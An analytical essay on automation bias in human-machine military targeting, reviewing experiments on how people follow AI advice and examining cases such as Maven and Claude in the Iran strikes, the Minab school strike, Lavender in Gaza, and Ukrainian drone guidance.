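In their example, a planner and an AI have an hour to assess a proposed cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. The attack might also cut off hospital data links. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so authority initially rises at a rate of 0.18. For about half an hour the planner and the AI learn from each other, and the expected military advantage slightly outweighs the expected harm. Then trust collapses faster than the model's oversight can reduce the AI's autonomy, and authority drops abruptly. The proportionality score is positive for 44% of the hour, about 26 minutes, so the planner has to delay, revise or abandon the attack.

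The equation helps explain why the brake acts late. With those starting values, the effects of shared awareness and uncertainty cancel out exactly, so if trust fell to zero and nothing else changed, the machine's authority would stop rising but wouldn't fall. A designer who wanted the machine to lose authority promptly in a confusing situation would have to give uncertainty much more weight.

The simulation used assumed numbers and no human subjects, so the 44% is not an estimate of how real teams perform. The model also makes military advantage depend partly on how much authority the AI has, so reducing that authority lowers the advantage by assumption. A real army would have to show that this happens. The model reduces proportionality to a score, although the law sets no numerical threshold for excessive harm.

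Maathuis and Cools also cite a 2025 experiment on search and rescue in which structured exercises helped people understand their robot partners, but better understanding did not necessarily improve the teams' performance.

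## How people weigh a machine's advice

The published DASH results don't show how often planners caught the software's mistakes. Psychologists and political scientists have measured this in other settings, usually by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, such as approving a strike on a farm machinery depot that software has labelled a rocket store. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. A planner whose software marks protected buildings, for example, might not look for a clinic that opened last month because the map shows nothing there.

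Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output despite good reason to accept it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example, although its crew seems to have misread the ship's display rather than distrusted it.

Curing one of these mistakes doesn't necessarily cure the other. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

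| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| After a warning not to trust the software | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| After she learns to spot one common false alarm | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| With a good second source of evidence | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The warning makes her reject more advice, both right and wrong, so she follows wrong advice less often but makes more mistakes overall. Learning about the false alarm halves her automation bias but doesn't change her aversion, and only the second source reduces both.

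An army might still prefer the 30 mistakes to the 20, because following a wrong nomination may kill a family, while rejecting a correct one may only leave a rocket store standing for another day. But if the software correctly warns that a building is a clinic, rejecting its advice may kill the people inside.

### Earlier experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. In a later experiment, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulation. In the simpler cases, wrong advice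 from software increased errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with having no software.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question with a military task and a much larger sample, about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. After most of their answers, they received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

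People changed their answers 23% of the time. They followed a well-tested human more readily than a well-tested algorithm, but preferred the algorithm when both were still being tested. The estimated chance that someone would change an answer on an algorithm's advice was 19% among those least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% among those in the middle, and fell to 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

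The curve shows how readily people change their minds, which only partly reflects automation bias, since about half the advice was right. Also, only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions about AI fully right, so the top of the knowledge scale is based on very few people.

In a 2024 study of simulated decisions about whether to kill, Holbrook and colleagues concluded that people trusted AI recommendations too much. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis the same year. According to Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), they found that human-machine teams produced worse outcomes than the human or the machine alone, whichever was more capable.

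A person can gain from using software even when the pair does worse than the software alone. If the person is right 80% of the time, the software 90% and the pair 86%, using the software has raised the person's accuracy by six points. The pair falls four points short of the software because the person sometimes overrules good advice and doesn't correct enough bad advice to make up for it.

### West Point cadets and the public

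Few of these experiments involved soldiers. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main results cover only the easy rounds, because in the hard ones a key feature was completely hidden and nobody could verify the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Algorithm aversion, measured as keeping one's own answer after correct advice, was almost the same in both groups, at 44.4% and 45.1%. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

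The two sets of figures differ because they have different denominators. Each of the 236 cadets did five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. That makes about 524 trials (236 × 5 × 4/9), very close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues report. The 516 must therefore be more or less all the easy trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. If half of it was wrong, as the design implies, the counts look like this:

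| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with wrong advice (assumed half) | 258 | 796 |
| Followed the wrong advice | 20 (7.8%) | 143 (18.0%) |
| Trials with right advice (assumed half) | 258 | 796 |
| Kept their answer after right advice | 229 (89%) | 718 (90%) |

The recalculated 7.8% and 18.0% are close to the model's 8.3% and 18.2%, which suggests that the assumption is sound. The recalculated figures are also more useful to an army, which needs to know how often people follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. The 3.9% is about half of the 7.8%, mainly because half the trials contained no wrong advice to follow.

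The count of algorithm aversion has a bigger problem. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy" had no reason to change her answer when the AI gave the same one, but the count would treat her as having rejected correct advice. If all 229 cases had been real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 229 of 258 trials, and so right at most 11% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the same cadets had scored 77% during practice. In many of the 229 cases, the first answer must therefore have been right.

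The paper doesn't report how often first answers were right in the easy rounds, so readers can estimate the true rate of aversion only roughly, from the practice scores. If 77% of the cadets' first answers were right, as in practice, they had a wrong answer to correct in about 59 of the 258 trials. They changed it in about 29 of those and refused in about 30, or half. The public scored 52% in practice. At that rate, they had a wrong answer to correct in about 382 trials and refused in about 304, or 80%.

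On these assumptions, the cadets were less averse to right advice than the public and less prone to follow wrong advice. That would support a prediction Kahn and colleagues thought their data contradicted. It would also undercut their finding that cadets reject right advice far more often than they follow wrong advice, since the numbers would be about 30 and 20 instead of 229 and 20. However, first answers in the real rounds may have been less accurate than in the practice rounds, which had no time limit, or more accurate if people learned from the feedback. If both groups had been right 65% of the time, their refusal rates would have been nearly equal, at 68% and 72%.

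The finding on wrong advice is more secure, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped but acknowledge they can't prove it. Cadets knew far more about AI than the public did. However, in a model that included AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, none of these made a significant difference to who followed wrong advice, while being a cadet still did. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, AI background should have made a significant difference too.

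The public's practice score of 52%, barely better than guessing, may be another explanation. Someone who can't tell two aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an adviser, so some of the public's 18% may be sensible deference. Practice scores didn't predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against this explanation, though perhaps not decisively after only five rounds. The three-year gap is also a concern. Kahn and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter because identifying aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, but between 2022 and 2025 many people used chatbots and saw them make mistakes.

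Cadets also considered how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was labelled well tested and 4.6% when it was labelled as still in testing, while the young members of the public made almost no distinction. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates of switching than its text, but cadets switch much less than the public in both.) Listening more to a well-tested system makes sense if the label is true. In this experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a manufacturer's exaggerated test report might mislead cadets more than the public.

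Kahn and colleagues point out that their design couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. It also couldn't distinguish distrust of the machine from participants' confidence in their own answers. Because the participants were cadets rather than serving officers, the researchers want similar experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other branches of the armed forces, whose age and experience might make them more or less prone to either mistake.

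An analyst who has worked with good software for a year may also behave differently from the participants in the experiment. Their advice was right only half the time, and ten rounds were too few for anyone to get used to relying on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. The 8.3% figure could therefore be too low for a targeting cell with reliable software.

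### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko, of the US Army War College, ran a conjoint experiment with more senior people, officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. He published the results in January 2026. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, which lets the researcher estimate how much each feature affects their judgments.

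The officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise and when people kept some control over it. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, and international oversight increased their trust. Lushenko concludes that this contradicts claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. In an earlier commentary for the Modern War Institute, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that service members on the whole questioned the merits of human-machine teaming in a hypothetical war against an enemy of roughly equal strength. He varied nine attributes, covering how the technology is used, for what outcomes and with what oversight.

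The officers surveyed were answering questions about trust, and one who says she would be careful may still approve the fortieth nomination of the night without much thought. The survey is better evidence of which systems officers would welcome than of how they would treat a particular output. Lushenko himself notes that soldiers are susceptible to automation bias, that some may be so sceptical of a machine that they keep interfering with it, and that people sometimes trust a machine because they have seen others do so.

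Human control could also lead people to trust a program too much. If a commander trusts a program because an analyst checks it, and the analyst trusts it because the commander has adopted it, each is relying on a judgment that the other may not have made.

### Following advice against one's own view

Jovchevski and colleagues at Delft University of Technology distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without looking at evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person looks at the evidence and follows the machine anyway.

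They count an error as bias only if the person could reasonably have recognised the contrary evidence, given her role, workload and equipment. By that standard, the error of the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado is hard to classify. The symbol on their screen and the lack of an IFF response both pointed to a missile. But Jovchevski and colleagues, who include the 2003 shootdowns among their examples, report that operators followed the system's classifications even after noticing that some displays were wrong. A faulty display is a reason to distrust the system, but the crew couldn't have learned from it that this particular track was a friendly aircraft.

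There is some evidence for the strong form, in which people see that a machine is wrong and obey it anyway, odd as that seems. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people saw how a stranger had behaved before and then decided whether to cooperate with them. Among those who thought the stranger would very probably not cooperate, only 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did after receiving advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

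Professionals, too, sometimes abandon their own judgment for a machine's. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

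Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 cases as strong automation bias and the 29 as successful consultations. This is weak evidence of bias, because an expert may have reasoned the same way in both kinds of case and been unlucky in one. A fairer test is whether changing one's mind helped on average. Here it did slightly more harm than good, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance.

Jovchevski and colleagues' moral argument doesn't depend on these numbers. An army keeps a person in the loop so that somebody weighs the reasons for and against a particular attack. Someone who sees evidence against the machine's advice and still follows it replaces those reasons with a single one, that the machine is usually right. She can no longer justify the attack to the people it affects by anything she knows about them. They consider a mistake made this way more troubling than the same mistake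 made by a weapon that people had openly allowed to decide.

A machine's record is relevant to judging a particular case. If software correctly identifies 95% of such buildings and an analyst 70%, an analyst who always prefers her own view will approve more attacks on the wrong buildings than one who follows the software. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational when it does much better than people at something people can't check. They object when someone has evidence against the machine's answer and gives it no weight.

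Suppose 95% of the software's nominations are right, so the odds that a nominated building is a rocket store are 19 to 1. An analyst then sees workers unloading tractors there, which she would expect to see at half of all machinery depots but only one rocket store in fifty. If the software hadn't already used this evidence, the sighting divides the odds by 25, to 0.76 to 1, and the chance that the building is a rocket store falls to 43%. She can trust the software in general and still have good reason to reject this nomination.

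Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that strong automation bias undermines the operator's autonomy. If a radiologist is confident that a growth looks dangerous but discharges the patient because the software classifies it as benign, she is acting against her own belief. They admit that this argument applies only to people who are confident in their own judgment. Someone who is unsure may reasonably defer, although her trust should fall if the machine keeps making mistakes. Institutions can also cause the problem. If staff must write a long justification each time they disagree with the software, they may gradually stop believing they are entitled to disagree. This may be the most useful part of the argument for an army, because an army can change its paperwork requirements.

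### What might reduce over-reliance

Training is the most popular remedy. The West Point results are consistent with training working, but they can't separate its effect from the effect of who applies to the academy and who is admitted. The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found is a reason for caution about short courses, since an hour's introduction to AI might move a soldier from the wary end of the curve to the middle, where people rely on AI too readily. This is only a possibility, because they compared different people rather than following the same people through a course. Professional experience doesn't reliably protect people either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and another in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

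Training is therefore more likely to work if it teaches people where a particular program fails, such as the false alarm in the first table. It could also include practice at noticing what the software hasn't flagged, which the West Point experiment did not test.

Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka and colleagues found in experiments that people made fewer errors of both commission and omission when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Holding them accountable for a different part of the task didn't help. An army that judges reviewers by how many files they clear might therefore see no fewer errors, or even more. It should also require as much written justification for approving a nomination as for rejecting one, so that agreeing with the software isn't less work than disagreeing.

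Changing the display may help too. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found that bias tends to be stronger when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. A program that shows "crates unloaded on three nights" may therefore leave more room for judgment than one that shows "strike". Explanations look less promising. In some studies that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, explanations didn't systematically reduce people's acceptance of wrong suggestions, and in some cases they increased it.

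Jovchevski and colleagues favour deliberate friction, meaning features that interrupt a person before she accepts an output. One of their proposals is the reflection machine, a program that asks questions instead of giving answers. Before an analyst approves the warehouse, it might ask what else the crates could contain and what she would expect to see if they held farm equipment. It would then follow up on her reply so that she couldn't rely on a stock phrase. They think this carries less risk of a new automation bias, because a question gives her no answer to defer to. But a question about the crates may draw her attention away from the school next door.

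They also recommend "defeaters", which are warnings that count against the machine's output. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the basis of the output, such as that the satellite picture is five months old. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, such as a business register that lists a machinery dealer at the address.

Support for both tools is still mostly theoretical. Researchers are exploring reflection machines in medicine and public safety, and some work suggests that they strengthen critical thinking, but that is weaker evidence than measurements showing that people follow fewer wrong recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that questions can become a formality, that too many defeaters may overload people or lead them to ignore every defeater, and that reflection takes time. Three minutes of questions would lengthen a half-hour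 review by only a tenth but take up half of a six-minute one, and a crew facing a missile would have no time for them.

Defeaters also need to be selective. Suppose 10 of 100 nominations are wrong, and a defeater appears on 8 of those and on 18 of the 90 right ones. Nearly a third of the warnings then point to a real mistake. If it instead appears on 72 of the right ones, only a tenth of the warnings do, and reviewers will probably learn to click past them. Even a selective defeater may encourage errors of omission, because a reviewer used to warnings may take the absence of one as a sign that a nomination is right, and so miss the two wrong nominations that didn't trigger one.

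A simpler kind of friction requires people to commit to their own view before they see the machine's. This should help against weak automation bias, because a reviewer can't form a view without looking at the evidence. It is much less certain to prevent the strong form. Many of the experts in Rosbach's study and the players in Klingbeil's abandoned assessments they had already made. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered before they received advice, and the screen then reminded them of their first answer. Kahn and colleagues had no group that saw the advice first, so their results can't show whether committing first reduced the number of people who followed it. Committing first might also increase algorithm aversion, if people defend an answer because they have already given it.

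Recording reviewers' first answers also shows how the software affects their judgment. Reviewers could assess one nomination in ten, chosen at random, from the raw imagery before seeing the software's label. If the army had planted known errors among these nominations, it could count how often reviewers corrected a wrong answer after seeing the label and how often they abandoned a right one.

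## Approving machine-generated targets in war

No army appears to have published measurements like these from a real war. The public evidence consists mostly of official assurances, leaks and interviews with people who approved targets. The assurances usually concern formal approval, meaning that someone with the authority to approve a target did so. An approval is effective only if that person also checked the target well enough that she would probably have refused a wrong one.

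*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional interactive story by the civilian harm watchdog Airwars, shows how human approval can be a formality. Software rates how likely a man called Christo is to belong to the enemy army. He scores seven out of ten, just enough for the software to classify him as a member. An analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating. She can't read the dialect of an intercepted text message, and no translator is available. She looks at some of Christo's social media posts and contacts, skips the rest of the evidence and confirms the rating.

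To find out whether a force's approvals are effective, an outsider would need to know at least four things.

- The time per target. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a file that a good team spent a week checking, but it is far too short for the only check.
- The evidence the reviewer saw, and whether any of it came from a source that the software hadn't used.
- The rejection rate, together with the number of wrong nominations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and a reviewer rejects 50. If she rejects exactly the wrong ones, her check is perfect. If she rejects 50 at random, she stops two or three of the wrong ones.
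- The consequences of refusing. An officer who has to defend every refusal to an impatient general will probably refuse less often, and her refusal achieves little if someone else then approves the target.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines the output of many sensors and AI models in one program. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users.

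A strike on a rocket lorry might go through the system like this:

1. Maven puts drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. A computer-vision model finds the lorry in the video and draws a yellow box around it.
3. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
4. A user selects the lorry as a possible target, and the program ranks the aircraft and missiles that could hit it by time, distance and fuel.
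5. The program passes the request up the chain of command for approval.
6. A user orders the strike, watches the result on video and files the damage assessment.

Language models also let users ask questions about the data. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first language model from a leading AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks. In Palantir's demonstrations, an analyst asks an AI assistant about the battlefield in plain English, and the assistant proposes courses of action.

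CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The evidence for speed is good, since Maven's first director has said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, and a program that reverses those shares could leave people much more time to check. The evidence that Maven preserves quality is weaker. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. In tests, human analysts were correct 84% of the time. The current models may well be better, but a reviewer would need to know by how much.

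*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell had the support of more than 2,000.

The comparison covers the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Probasco interviewed people who had worked on the software and watched one exercise. She was studying how the Army developed Maven and deliberately left out operational details, so she doesn't define "performance" or give an error rate. The 20 may also have relied on people outside the cell, such as those who train and maintain the models. The result is good evidence that Maven saves labour in finding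 targets and passing requests along, but exercises with practice targets can't show whether 20 people would notice a school as reliably as 2,000 would.

Probasco also reports that Army leaders hoped such units would one day make a thousand good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. At that rate, twenty people working without a break could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time, or 36 seconds each from two people.

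### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

According to CSIS, the opening day's total of more than 1,000 targets was ten times what was possible before Maven. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper has confirmed that his command used "a variety of advanced AI tools".

Accounts of what Claude did in the war vary widely. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the most modest role, saying that Claude scans and summarises documents. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN) cites several sources who said that tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. Military Times describes the largest role, in which Claude ranks targets semi-autonomously and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If that account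 is right, the lawyer who reviews a strike may start from a machine's argument that it is lawful. None of these accounts includes documents that would settle the matter, and different users may have used Claude for different things.

Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Neither contract term would prevent the Pentagon from having Claude suggest targets for a person to approve.

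According to Lyngaas, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

Independent reporting largely supports this as a claim about formal approval. Bloomberg's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), describes a process with several stages that all targets go through and that has traditionally involved analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. It also found that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. That doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a particular target, since preparing a list and reviewing its entries are different jobs. There are no public figures for the review time per target, the number of reviewers or the number of targets they rejected.

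In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether people review the AI's output, and at what point. They also asked whether a human had verified the school at Minab as a target, according to Common Dreams. Asking whether someone verified a particular target is more useful than asking whether a human was in the loop.

### The school at Minab

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike on the school. The Pentagon has not released its report, and no official finding made public so far establishes that AI played any part.

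According to their account, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Satellite images show that by about 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the Revolutionary Guard base it had once belonged to, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a military facility, so the analyst's correct judgment could not affect the strike seven years later.

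Before the war, staff loaded the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. It is unclear how much Maven's ranking contributed to that recommendation. The site then went through the human reviews, and confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Several people apparently relied on the same wrong entry, so each further review added little.

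The over-reliance the officials described was mainly a mistaken belief about what Maven checked. Some staff at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in them, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If reviewers assumed the data were current because Maven gave no warning, they made an error of omission, a form of automation bias, even if Maven worked as promised.

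The investigation also found that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut those teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the error.

Albergotti gave a different account in March, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. He blamed the people who had built the target list over decades and missed the changes at the site. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

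The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti and Bloomberg both trace the wrong label to human records, and neither claims that a model mistook the school for a barracks. Albergotti's sources explain where the error came from, and Bloomberg's also explain why later checks missed it. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a program can search far more material than a person. That is plausible if someone has set the program to look for signs of civilian use, but Maven already combined a great many sources and the error still went through.

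Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. The addition is sensible, but staff who expected too much of Maven may now expect the new function to catch everything.

A person could also have found the school without any AI. It had a website, and a Reuters investigation found it active on social media, according to Military Times. Spending ten minutes looking up each of 1,000 targets in public sources would have taken about 167 hours, or one day with seven people working at any one time. This would have missed places with no online presence, and hindsight makes the right search look more obvious than it was. Even so, the effort seems small compared with that of an opening assault of this size.

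The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies here. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed in this duty and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) argues that the report could have said more to make a convincing case. The verification finding doesn't depend on whether AI was involved. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

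Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers have said they intend to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and there is no sign that they have published it since. The House version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, so it could delay the deadline by not declaring the report complete.

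### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The best-known description of rapid approval comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that reportedly marked people as suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, whereas the Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other structures. At one stage Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets.

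One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also quotes this statement. The magazine's sources said that the check was mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and that the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

If 10% of the whole list was wrong, it contained 3,700 people who did not belong on it. Checking only whether each person was male would catch few of these errors. If 95% of the people listed by mistake were men, even a perfect check would miss 95% of the errors, whether the reviewer spent 20 seconds or ten minutes on it.

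At 20 seconds per name, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour per name, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 days for a hundred reviewers working eight hours a day. An army might not have that many qualified people in the first weeks of a war. But most people on such a list are not about to attack anyone, so the pressure to finish quickly comes largely from the pace the army has chosen.

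The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said the army's directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

Part of this dispute is about terminology, because a database that combines sources can also be used to rank people. The disagreement over how targets were checked matters more. Both accounts could be accurate if staff didn't follow the directive requiring an independent examination, since the directive is evidence of what the army ordered and the officers described what they say they did.

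The officers' account has weaknesses too. They spoke anonymously, and six people can't describe the practice of a whole army. The officer who gave the figure of 20 seconds said he spent that long "at this stage", so someone else may have examined the target earlier or later. The interviews are serious evidence that some approvals were only formal, but they don't show what share were. The army could determine that share from its own records of who opened each file, for how long, and how often they rejected targets.

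### Data fusion and terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine uses AI to find targets and to hit them. Its Delta system puts drone video, satellite images and reports from soldiers on a shared map. The United States gave Ukrainian forces a basic version of Maven after Russia's invasion in 2022 to help them identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings. Airwars reports mixed results, because snow, dense foliage and decoys can hinder the software.

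When software combines sources, people still decide whether an object on the map is what its label says and whether to attack it. A shared map can make two reports drawn from the same video look independent.

Terminal guidance software steers a drone through the last part of its flight, where Russian jamming often cuts the video link. Before that, the pilot flies towards the target by live video, picks out a vehicle and locks the software onto it. The pilot has still chosen the particular vehicle, much as a pilot does with a fire-and-forget missile. If the drone flies at 25 metres per second and locks on from 500 metres away, it reaches the vehicle in 20 seconds. In that time a soldier could climb out and surrender, and if the link is down, nobody could call off the attack.

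Software that searches for targets by itself would leave less to the operator's judgment, but it still has trouble with camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones for the Ukrainian front, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets". A person who knows the area can notice tracks that lead into a hedge. This gives armies a practical reason to keep people in the search, but that reason will weaken as the software improves. Matviyuk wants drones to rely on the human operator "less and less", according to Air Force Times.

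He is one manufacturer with an interest in selling autonomy, so his remarks are better evidence of what developers want than of what most crews do. Crews can reject a target before locking on, but there are no public figures for how often they do or how often they lock onto the wrong thing.

### What secrecy and missing records hide

An army may be unable to say what AI contributed to a strike even if it wants to. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said later that month that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near it. The US military acknowledged killing him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

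When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a military spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, since investigators can find no sign of AI simply because nobody recorded its use. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says none so far has examined the technology used to choose the target.

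The gap also leads critics to overstate their claims. The British magazine Prospect wrote that Airwars had confirmed the use of AI targeting in the strike that killed al-Rawi. Airwars said only that its investigation "appeared" to have identified such a case.

Keeping a record of AI's part in a strike would not be hard. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Project Maven, already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. If that notice stayed attached to the target file until the strike, an investigator could at least see which parts AI had generated. Maven handles everything from detection to damage assessment, so it could also log what each reviewer opened and for how long, though this would not show whether the reviewer had thought about the evidence.

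For the wars discussed here, the public knows very little about the four things that would separate effective from formal approval:

| | US strikes on Iran | Lavender | Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per target | Unknown; Maven cut the preparation of target lists to minutes | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Unknown |
| Evidence the reviewer saw | At Minab, an outdated classification; otherwise unknown | Disputed | Live video until the pilot locks on or loses the link |
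| Rejection rate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Consequences of refusing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Minab disaster shows that a target can pass through several reviews with a wrong label, even when a search of public sources would have cast doubt on it, but not how often this happens. If there is one known error among 1,000 targets, reviewers may have stopped 99 of 100 wrong nominations, or they may have stopped none because there was only one.

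Some of the secrecy is justified because technical details could help an enemy deceive a classifier. That doesn't justify withholding the average review time or the share of nominations that reviewers rejected in a campaign that has ended. An enemy would learn little about any sensor from those figures, and the public could use them to judge whether "humans make decisions" means more than a person signing off on the machine's nominations.

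## Does teaming change the nature of human judgment in targeting?

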